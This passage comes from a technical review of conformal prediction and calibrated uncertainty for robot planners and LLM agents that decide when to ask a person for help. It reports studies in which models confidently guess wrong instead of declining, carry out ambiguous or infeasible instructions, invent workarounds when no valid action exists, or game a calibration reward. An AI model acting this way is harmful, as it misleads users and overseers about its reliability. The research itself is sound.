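| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, cutting the ask rate from 100% to 12.7% at the 95% target. The extra penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions at that target and almost none at 96%. It therefore helps least at strict targets, where large sets cause the most trouble.

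The planners also succeeded more often than the targets required. With an 85% target, CoFineLLM's missions succeeded 97% of the time, although conformal prediction with 400 calibration missions should give a success rate close to 85%. This may be because a robot can reach a ball by several routes, while calibration counts only the labelled route as right. If so, a score that accepted every good route would allow a higher cut-off and fewer questions from either model.

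The gains persisted when Wang and colleagues tested the models, without recalibrating, on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 missions, CoFineLLM asked for help at 6.0% of steps, compared with 11.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether this would carry over to a kitchen, because people have to write and label kitchen instructions, while a simulator can generate thousands of correct grid missions. Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of their own planner, and this raised the help rate in simulation by 14% on average, mainly because the model did badly on kinds of ambiguity they had left out of the training data. Their unmodified GPT-4 planner did better than any fine-tuned one at most success rates.

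### How well current models know when they are wrong

An agent that looks things up has a different calibration problem from one that answers from memory. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer questions and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model answered without tools, with a tool described in the prompt, and after reinforcement learning to use the tool. They measured its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions. A well-calibrated model would have low confidence on these.

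| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, from the prompt | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Python | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Running code made it less confident, though the models that ran code were still about 88% confident in their mistakes. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a program can crash or return an error, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as evidence of being right. Search raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, but the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. If a developer calibrates a planner without its search tool,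 the cut-off will probably be wrong once the tool is switched on.

Rescaling a model's confidence does little to help an agent decide when to ask for help. Xuan and colleagues used temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's confidence signal by a fixed factor. On a separate set of factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.583, but the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one stayed at 0.702. A conformal cut-off on a single score depends only on the order of the scores, so this correction would not reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

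Training did change the order. Xuan and colleagues rewarded the model for right answers and for confidence that matched the result, and the 0.702 rose to 0.763, with a calibration error of 0.192. An earlier reward formula gave no reward for an answer with zero confidence, whether it was right or wrong. With it, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3% while its calibration looked excellent. The better formula always rewards a right answer more than a wrong one. These results come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues don't know how they change with size.

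The best recent figures for the largest models measure how readily they guess. They come from AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that lets models decline to answer, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share where it guessed wrongly instead of declining. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These leading models' rates therefore differ by a factor of about 15.

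A low hallucination rate does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that declines nearly every question will have a rate close to zero. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lead on the overall score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones.

### What factual questions show about choosing actions

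The guessing figures show how a model acts on its uncertainty when nobody sets a threshold for it. They are a good reason to be wary of an agent whose prompt simply tells it to ask when unsure, but they are much less relevant to a planner like KnowNo, where the software decides when to ask. A model that guesses on 59% of the facts it doesn't know may still give its wrong guesses lower probabilities than its right answers, which is all the conformal step needs.

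Some planning mistakes are factual errors, such as a robot believing that a steel bowl is safe in a microwave, and a model that knows more will make fewer of them. But the right drawer for the Coke depends on the person, so more general knowledge can't settle it. Better models should therefore need to ask fewer questions about the world but still need to ask about preferences that nobody has told them.

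An agent's confidence in an action also has to include a prediction of what the environment will do next, such as whether the drawer will open or the website will accept the form. Factual tests don't measure how well an agent predicts this. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found none that tested whether an error detector trained on factual questions can also spot wrong actions in long tasks with tools.

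## Unclear requests, missing skills and the help each needs

A low confidence score can mean that the request fits several actions, or that the robot can't carry out the one action the user means. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the top cupboard. If there are two bowls on the counter, the planner might give 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.44 to the metal one. If there is one bowl but the arm can't reach the cupboard, it might give 0.48 to lifting the bowl and 0.44 to "an option not listed here". KnowNo's prediction set could contain two options in either case, so the robot would ask a question. Asking which bowl the person means solves the first problem, but in the second case the arm still can't reach the cupboard after the person confirms the request.

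Asking what the user wants can't give an agent a skill it lacks, so the question is wasted under the expected-cost rule. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that a single confidence score can hide the difference between such problems. Unclear intent may call for a clarifying question, doubt about an action's effect may call for another look, and an infeasible plan may call for a different skill.

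Current models are bad at noticing either problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The models held back on 41.3% of requests for an object that wasn't there, but on only 2.6% of requests that matched several objects. Putting an explicit policy for holding back in the prompt raised one model's overall rate from 15.4% to 88.3% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the benchmark called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

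The software that moves the arm doesn't catch impossible requests either. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two versions of GR00T, a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Given impossible instructions, they never held still in 400 episodes, and the two versions completed some other task in the scene in 61% and 73% of episodes. A check on what the robot can do therefore has to come from outside that software.

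### Ten plans and "none of the above"

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, from a Carnegie Mellon University team, presents Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which adds such a check. KnowNo's options are sentences from a language model, and nothing ensures that the arm can carry them out. The options in UPS describe the predicted results of movements that the robot's control policy has proposed.

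In one test of UPS, a robot arm puts a cup in one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". Its control policy learned from 100 human demonstrations and produces a slightly different movement each time.

1. The policy proposes ten movements from the current camera view.
2. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images from actions, predicts the result of each. The policy plans only short bursts of movement, and the results of single bursts look alike. The software therefore feeds each predicted view back to the policy, which plans the next burst from it, until the whole grasp or placement is complete.
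3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as "the cup is in the left bin". The software merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model gives each option a probability, and a conformal cut-off calibrated on whole tasks turns these into a prediction set.

The robot makes two or three such checks per task, and the contents of the prediction set determine the response each time.

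| Prediction set | What happens |
|---|---|
| One plan | The robot carries it out until the next check |
| Two or more options | The robot asks, rewrites the instruction using the answer, and checks again |
| Only "none of the above" | A person takes control of the arm, and the robot learns from the correction |

During a correction, the person steers the arm with a hand controller while the software records how their movements differ from those the policy would have made. A small additional network learns to predict that difference, and a classifier learns when to apply it. In later tasks, the robot applies the correction to five of its ten proposals and leaves the other five unchanged to preserve what it could already do. The team then recalibrates because the robot now proposes different movements.

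The rule makes the robot ask a question when the set contains one plan and "none of the above", because that set has two members. If the request was clear and the only doubt is whether the movement will work, the answer adds nothing, and the next check may produce the same set.

### Averaging over what the user might mean

The ten proposals can bias the vision-language model. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole, although the user may be left-handed. UPS avoids this by splitting the judgement into parts. The model lists the possible intents θ behind the instruction *L*, estimates how likely each one is, and scores every option *y* as if that intent were certain. The software then takes the weighted average:

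P(*y* | *L*) = Σ over θ of P(*y* | θ) × P(θ | *L*).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user being right-handed. For a right-handed user, the right-hand hole scores 0.95 and "none of the above" scores 0.05, and for a left-handed user these scores are reversed. The weighted average for the right-hand hole is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for "none of the above". With a cut-off of 0.35, both options stay in the set, so the robot asks which hand the user prefers. If the user answers "left", the score for "none of the above" rises to 0.95, and a person has to step in because the robot lacks the skill.

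The result depends on the model's estimates of what the user intends. If the model put the chance that the user is right-handed at 0.9, which is closer to the true rate among people, "none of the above" would score 0.14 and the robot would use the right-hand hole without asking, a choice that would be wrong for one user in ten.

The team compared this score with asking the model directly for probabilities and with having it reason step by step before giving them. Reasoning first often made the model treat almost every request as ambiguous, with clarification rates near 100%. The intent-based score gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions asked. The model's written probabilities also worked better than its token probabilities, which favoured certain options so strongly that other valid ones were often left out.

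### What 40 test cases can show

For each task, the team calibrated the system on 80 cases, half with ambiguous instructions and half with clear ones, and tested it on 40 more with the same split. The target coverage was 85%. Forewarn, the main competing method, also has a vision-language model choose among predicted results, but it doesn't calibrate or ask questions. The table shows how often the robot put the cup where the user wanted it.

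| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
| UPS after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials and could be luck. The drop in wrong actions, from eight of the 20 ambiguous trials with Forewarn to two with UPS, is better evidence. In five other trials, UPS correctly called for help, which the success rate counts as failure.

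Learning from corrections turned some of those calls for help into successes, but wrong actions rose from three to six across all 40 trials. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are a reason to check whether a robot that learns new skills also starts acting when it should ask for help.

After learning, the robot succeeded in 34 of 40 trials (85%), which the team presents as support for the guarantee, though the true success rate could be from about 70% to 94%. The final rates were lower on the two harder tasks, at about 73% for inserting a block into a hole and 68% for fitting a simulated nut onto a peg. The team says the robot fell short because precise contact between objects is hard to predict. The guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are correct, so an error in either can cause failures that the calibration doesn't detect.

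The test is even weaker evidence about missing skills, because only five of the 20 clear test instructions asked for a placement that none of the ten proposals achieved. Even if UPS handled all five correctly, its true success rate on such cases could still be below 50%. For the cup task, the team drew the test and calibration instructions from the same list, with new proposals from the policy for the test, so the results don't show how UPS handles unfamiliar wording.

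The 85% target also doesn't show that the sets leave out a valid option more often for ambiguous requests than for clear ones. With 80 calibration cases, the cut-off comes from the 69th smallest score, so the sets leave out a valid option in the 11 cases above it. The team reports that at most three of the clear cases had scores above 0.5, while nearly all ambiguous cases scored between 0.5 and 0.7. At least eight of the 11 misses must therefore be ambiguous, which is at least a fifth of the ambiguous calibration cases. When the set leaves out a valid option, the robot usually acts on its top-ranked option without asking.

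### Counting the person's effort

The team compared UPS with two standard ways of deciding when a person should take control. In HG-DAgger, a person watches every run and steps in when they think it is necessary. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and calls for help when the copies choose different movements. Such disagreement is a poor sign of failure, since each copy may have chosen a different good way to pick up a cup.

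The intervention rate is the share of a run's steps that need a person, averaged over all runs.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block in a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These rates count a question as one step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering the arm. In the cup task, if a run lasts 100 steps and half of the runs include one question, counting each question as ten steps would raise the rate for UPS from 0.06 to about 0.105, level with HG-DAgger. But the rates leave out the attention of the person who has to watch every HG-DAgger run. UPS probably does save effort, but how much depends on how much people mind being interrupted.

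The team also gave all three methods the same number of corrections to learn from. On the cup task, HG-DAgger succeeded on 50% of clear and 55% of ambiguous instructions, and EnsembleDAgger on 40% and 50%. Neither uses a vision-language model to choose among ten proposals. That selection step alone took Forewarn to 80% on clear instructions. It probably accounts for most of the gap between these two methods and UPS, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method collects better corrections.

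### Separate scores for the request and the action

Low confidence can also have different causes in software agents. An online shopping agent may report it because a store sells 50 similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a size. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model give two numbers in one call at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its next action is to help, given its understanding of the goal. The agent must ask for clarification if request uncertainty is at least 0.5.

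Matsnev built two tests by removing details from half of the tasks in existing benchmarks. In a simulated web shop, Matsnev removed words such as "black" or "leather" from the goal. In the ALFWorld household simulation, the goal omitted either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full goal and continued.

Five models each attempted 100 tasks per test. The F1 score combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent asked. Of the two rival methods, one used a single confidence score, and the other also kept past scores in the agent's memory.

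| Method | Web shop, average F1 | ALFWorld, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The improvement is large, but an agent that asked on every task would score about 0.67 on both tests, because half of its questions would be needed and it would miss no incomplete task. The web shop result is poor by that standard, which only one of the five models beat. In ALFWorld, the separate scores did identify incomplete goals, leading to the right choice between asking and going ahead in about 68% of tasks, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks.

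The right threshold also depends on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 in ALFWorld cut the share of incomplete tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%, but improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88. The method does not guarantee an error rate. A developer could use labelled tasks to choose the threshold, though the method's main appeal is that it doesn't need them.

The extra instructions may make the agent worse at its main task. Average task success across all benchmarks was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with separate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's success on a harder set of simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that the agent sometimes spent most of its reasoning on whether the goal was complete and little on the action. The design also doesn't use action confidence to trigger anything, so an agent that understands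 the goal but can't achieve it gets no help.

### Adding refusal and the cost of each mistake

A person may ask for something the robot can't or shouldn't do, which calls for neither a question nor a lesson. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected cost. The operator sets the costs, for example:

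| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With these costs, when an instruction has an 80% chance of being clear, whether the robot should try it or ask for help depends on the other 20%. If that is the chance that the instruction is infeasible, trying has an expected cost of 0.6 and asking 1.0, so the robot should try. If it is the chance that the instruction is unsafe, trying has an expected cost of 4.0 and asking 1.2, so the robot should ask.

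CATWAY calculates its probabilities with a formula that combines ten sampled answers with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The formula was fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two prompting methods and an agent with no safeguard. It carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. In a factory cell and on an indoor delivery robot, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons.

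The tests covered decisions about written instructions, without a robot, and the rival methods had no labelled examples to learn from. Derner also finalised the set of candidate designs after seeing test results, which may make the chosen design look better than it is.

### Thinking longer instead of asking

A robot may also be uncertain about something it can judge from general knowledge, rather than about the user's wishes or its own skills. For example, a robot looking for a bed in an unfamiliar building may see a sofa and have to judge whether a bed is likely to be nearby. It doesn't need to ask anyone, because the answer depends on what homes are usually like. *CovNav* (October 2026) responds to this kind of uncertainty by making the model reason for longer.

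The robot's onboard model, Qwen3-8B, first gives a quick yes-or-no answer. Conformal prediction turns the probabilities of the two answers into a set. If the set holds one answer, the robot uses the quick result. If it holds both or neither, the same model reasons through the question step by step, and the robot accepts the result.

| Method | Success, HM3D v1 | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|
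| Always quick | 51.5% | 0.63 s |
| CovNav | 62.8% | 0.72 s |
| Always slow | 64.2% | 3.40 s |

On HM3D v1, a set of simulated buildings, CovNav used slow reasoning for only 12.4% of queries and kept most of the benefit of slow reasoning. With 100 searches per set of buildings, the 1.4-point gap between CovNav and slow reasoning means little. The gain over quick answers is more convincing because it also appeared in two other sets, at 7 and 9 points.

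The conformal step contributes less than its name suggests. CovNav sets the error level at 0.5, which guarantees only that the set contains the right answer at least half the time, and a random choice between yes and no would do the same. Raising the error level also increased slow reasoning, from 8.2% of queries at 0.2 to 22.4% at 0.8, because once the cut-off passes 0.5, raising it further only produces more empty sets, each of which triggers slow reasoning.

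A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the raw probability did almost as well as CovNav. It succeeded in 60.9% of searches, about two fewer per 100, and used slow reasoning on 10.1% of queries. Calibration may help more when a good threshold is hard to guess, since a fixed threshold of 0.8 succeeded in only 54.2% of searches and used slow reasoning on 42.7% of queries.

Longer reasoning can't reveal which of two bowls a person wants, and it may make a guess look justified. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 models held back less often at higher reasoning effort, and suggest that the extra reasoning may encourage a model to construct a plausible plan or workaround when no valid action exists.

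## What the guarantee assumes about the world and the person who answers

KnowNo's guarantee that a robot will complete 85% of its tasks depends on conditions that may not hold in an ordinary kitchen. New instructions must come from the same source as the calibration cases. The robot must see the scene correctly and be able to carry out the action it chooses, and the person must answer its questions correctly. If the planner reads messages from other agents, those messages must not distort its scores. Even if these conditions hold, the 85% is an average across harmless and dangerous instructions.

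### When the kitchen changes

Suppose the right action passes the confidence cut-off in 89% of the calibration kitchens, but only 60% of the time in a new home whose owner keeps food in unlabelled tubs. Statisticians call this kind of change distribution shift. The robot's success rate falls to 60% in that home, and the robot can't detect the drop unless someone supplies the right answers.

*INSIGHT* (2025) tests help triggers for robots that turn images directly into movement. Its conformal baselines formally keep their guarantee only in runs that match the calibration data, so a change as small as moving or turning the objects, or adding unfamiliar ones, is enough to lose it.

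Developers can also cause a shift by changing the model or how it is run. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) works out which guarantees still hold when a language model's inference set-up no longer matches the one used for calibration. This problem arises when a planner's provider replaces the model, because the planner's cut-off was set using the old model's scores.

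An agent that keeps learning shifts its own distribution, which is why UPS recalibrates after each round of corrections. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a similar loop, in which updating a safety margin changes the agents' behavior and therefore their later scores, by including an allowance in the threshold. For example, if an update can raise any score by at most 0.05, adding 0.05 to q̂ preserves the coverage but makes the sets larger.

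*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of remedy. One reweights the calibration cases. If 10% of them involved a microwave and 30% of the new user's instructions do, each microwave case gets a weight of 3 and every other case a weight of 7/9. This requires knowing how the mix has changed, and it works only if the planner's scores on each kind of instruction have stayed the same.

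The other family, online conformal prediction, moves the threshold while the agent works. After each decision,

new q̂ = q̂ + γ × (miss − ε),

where "miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the right action and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, a miss raises q̂ by 0.0425, so a confidence cut-off of 0.30 drops to about 0.26 and the robot asks more. Each correct set lowers q̂ by 0.0075, and it takes nearly six of them to undo one miss.

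Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, give a short proof of what this achieves. Adding up the updates over *W* decisions shows that q̂ has changed by γ × (number of misses − ε*W*). But q̂ can't wander far. Once it passes 1, every action is in the set, so no further miss can push it up, and once it falls below 0, every set is empty and the resulting miss pushes it back. The total change is therefore at most 1 + γ, and

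share of misses ≤ ε + (1 + γ)/(γ*W*).

The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. The bound is loose over short periods, though. With the numbers above, it allows a miss rate of up to 36% over 100 decisions, 20% over 400 and 16% over 2,000. A larger step size γ tightens the bound, but at γ = 0.5 a single miss would raise q̂ by 0.425, and the robot would then ask about almost everything for a while.

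This is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it covers the long-run average and not the next decision. A rule that kept every action in 85 decisions out of 100 and none in the other 15 would meet it without using any information about the kitchen. Misses also tend to cluster just after a change, because the threshold moves in response to them.

Huang and colleagues used the method in a driving simulator. A predictor estimated how close the nearest car would be three steps later, and the car switched from a fast policy to a cautious one when that estimate, plus the current threshold, indicated too much danger. They trained everything at 20–30 metres per second and then allowed speeds of up to 50. In 40-second runs, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching policy 34.9. Much of that gain came from driving more slowly (25.3 metres per second against 36.0), although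 at the same collision rate the car drove faster with this method than with rival uncertainty estimates. A policy that received the threshold as an extra input and learned from rewards how to use it lasted only 20.1 seconds.

### Feedback that arrives only sometimes

A car's prediction can be checked three steps later, but a household robot that acts without asking may never learn that the person wanted the other drawer. The online update can't run without that feedback, so the robot would mostly learn from the cases where it asked.

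*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the update to this situation. When no feedback arrives, the threshold stays where it is. When feedback arrives, the method divides the update by *p*, the probability of getting feedback at that moment. If people correct the robot at one step in five, each correction counts five times, which on average makes up for the four steps without feedback. The long-run bound still holds with a larger error term, but only as an average over when feedback happens to arrive, because a robot that by bad luck received no feedback would never move its threshold. The method also needs a good estimate of *p*. If people mostly step in when the robot is wrong, mistakes will dominate the feedback and the robot will become too cautious.

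ConformalDAgger is an imitation learning system, meaning that the robot learns to copy a person's demonstrations. The robot's actions are positions in space, so the prediction set is an interval around the movement it proposes. The robot asks the person to take over when the interval grows too wide, and it later retrains on the corrections.

In simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place the expert preferred, and the expert changed that place at the fifth of 15 rounds. ConformalDAgger raised the share of steps with a human intervention from about 20%, the rate at which the simulated expert stepped in unprompted, to about 60%. The share stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which requests help when several copies of the policy disagree. EnsembleDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action up to 100% of the time after the change, and the miss rate later settled around 40%. ConformalDAgger's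 miss rate peaked at 40% and settled around 20%. EnsembleDAgger's copies had all learned from the same old demonstrations, so they could agree on a wrong action.

ConformalDAgger's advantage appeared only when the expert's preference changed. The methods behaved similarly when that preference stayed fixed, and ConformalDAgger was comparable to the others when only the robot's starting position changed.

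Zhao and colleagues then had a real robot arm wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The robot learned from 50 straight-line demonstrations, then the person switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help with the new stroke. After retraining, its zigzag looked more distinct than the one produced with EnsembleDAgger, though this was judged only by eye.

The interval is calibrated, but the width at which the robot asks for help is hand-tuned, so the user can't choose a success rate as they can with KnowNo. The method also assumes that the person always replies when the robot asks.

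### Failures that an average hides

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 instructions could start a fire or ruin an appliance, and the planner is confidently wrong about all 50. If its sets contain the right action for the other 950, coverage is exactly 95%. That meets a developer's 95% target, even though the robot fails on all 50 hazardous instructions.

Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee 95% coverage on each individual instruction without assumptions about the data. They add that applied papers sometimes describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty anyway.

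Separate cut-offs for each group, like those Sadinle and colleagues use for rare classes, can guarantee coverage within each group. The developer defines the groups in advance, such as "any candidate action uses heat" and "everything else", and the ordinary proof applies within each. If a situation belongs to several groups, the robot can use the lowest of their confidence cut-offs, which keeps the guarantee for every group but leads to some extra questions.

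This requires more data, and the table gives the fewest cases a single group needs. The stronger guarantee, which covers the calibration set in hand, allows a 1% chance of a bad set, as KnowNo does. The last column assumes that the group makes up 5% of ordinary instructions.

| Error level in the group | Cases, average guarantee | Cases, guarantee for the set in hand | Ordinary instructions to collect for the stronger guarantee |
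|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 19 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 | 9,180 |

At the speed Ren and colleagues report, labelling 459 single decisions would take under two hours, so the hard part is finding them. A developer can invent dangerous instructions instead, but the guarantee then covers the invented dangers, which may differ from real ones.

With so few cases, the cut-off will be low and the robot will probably ask about nearly every dangerous instruction. That seems fine because these are 5% of all instructions, so asking about every one adds at most five percentage points to the ask rate. Setting the error level at 1% for them and 15% for the rest would also give a ruined microwave more weight than the wrong soda, as the expected-cost rule does.

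But groups protect only against dangers the developer thought of. If the planner doesn't recognise that a plate has a metal rim, a rule based on visible metal puts the instruction in the harmless group.

### What the robot sees and what its arm can do

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the planner's text input describes the scene correctly. If the camera misses a plastic bowl and the text lists only a metal one, the prediction set may contain a single action, and the robot would then microwave the metal bowl without asking for help.

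A developer can extend the guarantee to such errors by collecting the calibration cases through the same camera. Scenes in which the camera missed the right object lower the cut-off, as poor lists of options do, so the robot asks more often. The allowance ε then covers camera errors as well as planning errors, as long as the camera fails as often in the user's home as it did during calibration. The developer must photograph real scenes, which takes longer than describing them in text.

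Failures of movement are harder to handle, because a person's answer can't make the gripper hold the bowl. KnowNo's kitchen arm succeeded only about 86% of the time, so the plans would have had to be right in about 99% of cases for 85% of tasks to succeed. A 90% target would have been impossible however many questions the robot asked. Ren and colleagues hope to include the uncertainty of both the vision model and the movement software in a later version.

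Another approach, in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), calibrates a warning about the movement itself. A person watches the robot and stops it whenever a run becomes unsafe, which takes less effort than steering it. The method compares new situations with those recorded in these runs and issues warnings that will flag a user-chosen share of future errors. But the guarantee limits only missed errors, and a system that warned constantly would satisfy it, so the method's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises to flag the promised share.

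### Wrong answers from the person

KnowNo's proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. Suppose ε = 0.15, so the prediction set leaves out the right action in at most 15% of tasks. If the robot asks a question in 60% of tasks and the person answers 10% of those questions wrongly, the wrong answers can cause failures in up to another 6% of tasks, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to 79%.

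Wrong answers lower the success rate more on longer tasks, because the robot asks more questions. At the ask rate in KnowNo's food-sorting test, a robot would ask about 1.7 questions in a three-step task. If the person got 10% of the answers wrong, success could fall 17 percentage points below the 75% target.

Lowering ε helps only up to a point. For the robot to reach 85% success despite these wrong answers, ε has to fall to 0.08 if the stricter cut-off makes it ask in 70% of tasks instead of 60%. A target of 95% is impossible if the robot still has to ask in 60% of tasks, because the person's mistakes alone could make 6% of tasks fail. Extra questions can even lower the success rate, for example if the robot would have been wrong in 5% of the cases it newly asks about and the person is wrong in 10% of them. The condition (*q* − *p*)*L* > *c* from the expected-cost rule excludes those questions,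 but a conformal cut-off doesn't.

How often people answer wrongly depends partly on what the question is about. Someone who asks for the Coke in the middle drawer knows what they want better than any planner does, but they may know less about which plastics melt. A tired operator supervising several robots may also just choose the first option. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

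### How people choose from a prediction set

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simple models of the person who answers. An "expert verifier" picks the right answer whenever the set contains it, so their accuracy depends only on coverage. A "random guesser" picks a member of the set at random, so when the set contains the right answer, they choose it half the time from two options and a quarter of the time from four. KnowNo's proof assumes the expert verifier.

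Real people fall in between. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered randomized trial with 450 paid participants, who named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, classified the emotion in Reddit comments, or identified what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third got no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set had about the same coverage, which the participants were told.

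People were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three sets in all three tasks, with medium effect sizes. The conformal sets were smaller on average (1.7 to 2.5 answers), and people could tell from their size when the model was unsure. People weren't consistently faster with them.

The emotion task gave discouraging results for robots that rely on a person's answer. The sets contained the right emotion 92% of the time, but participants chose it only 59% of the time. When the set contained the right answer, they therefore picked it at most 64% of the time. The model's own top answer was right 67% of the time, so handing the decision to a person lowered accuracy. The same was true of the names task, although people with help beat the model on photographs.

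A robot's question about what its user wants is easier to answer than the trial's questions, because the user already knows the answer, while the participants had to work it out. The trial is more representative of questions of fact, or of questions that an operator answers on someone else's behalf.

Set size also affected people's accuracy. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used the same model but a less efficient procedure that raised the average set from 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did best when the set held one answer, and the less efficient procedure produced fewer of those sets. An agent that asks only about sets with several members therefore sends people the cases they find hardest. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), which varied image difficulty, also reported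 much larger sets for images that were hard for the model.

People also use sets in different ways. In an image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants formed their own judgement and then checked whether the set contained it, while others considered only the labels in the set. Suppose a robot asks "plastic or metal?" when the person meant the ceramic bowl in the cupboard. Someone who checks their own judgement will say "neither" and the robot will stop, but someone who starts from the options may choose plastic, and the robot will then do the wrong thing.

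It is disputed whether the person should be free to answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), a study with 2,751 participants, people who had to choose from the set did better than people who could overrule it. But the restriction harms people who would have been right on their own when the set omits their answer, and *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies this trade-off between accuracy and harm. The argument for allowing answers outside the set is stronger for a household robot than in these studies, since the user is usually the authority on what they want. A "none of these" button would allow such answers with little downside.

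### Requirements for a longer conversation

KnowNo asks for help, receives one answer and acts. Many exchanges take several rounds, and what the system shows in one round changes what the person thinks in the next. Calibration on past cases can't account for this, so Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) use an entirely online method in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*.

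In each round, the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI replies with its own set. The user sets limits on two kinds of error. Counterfactual harm occurs when the AI's set leaves out a right answer that was in the person's set. A complementarity error occurs when neither set contains the right answer. The user can also define exactly what counts as each error, for instance counting harm only if the person had kept the right answer in their set for two rounds.

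The algorithm keeps one threshold for answers the person has proposed and another for those they haven't. After each conversation, once the correct answer is known, it adjusts both thresholds with the same kind of update as before. The same kind of bound holds, with no assumptions about how the person behaves.

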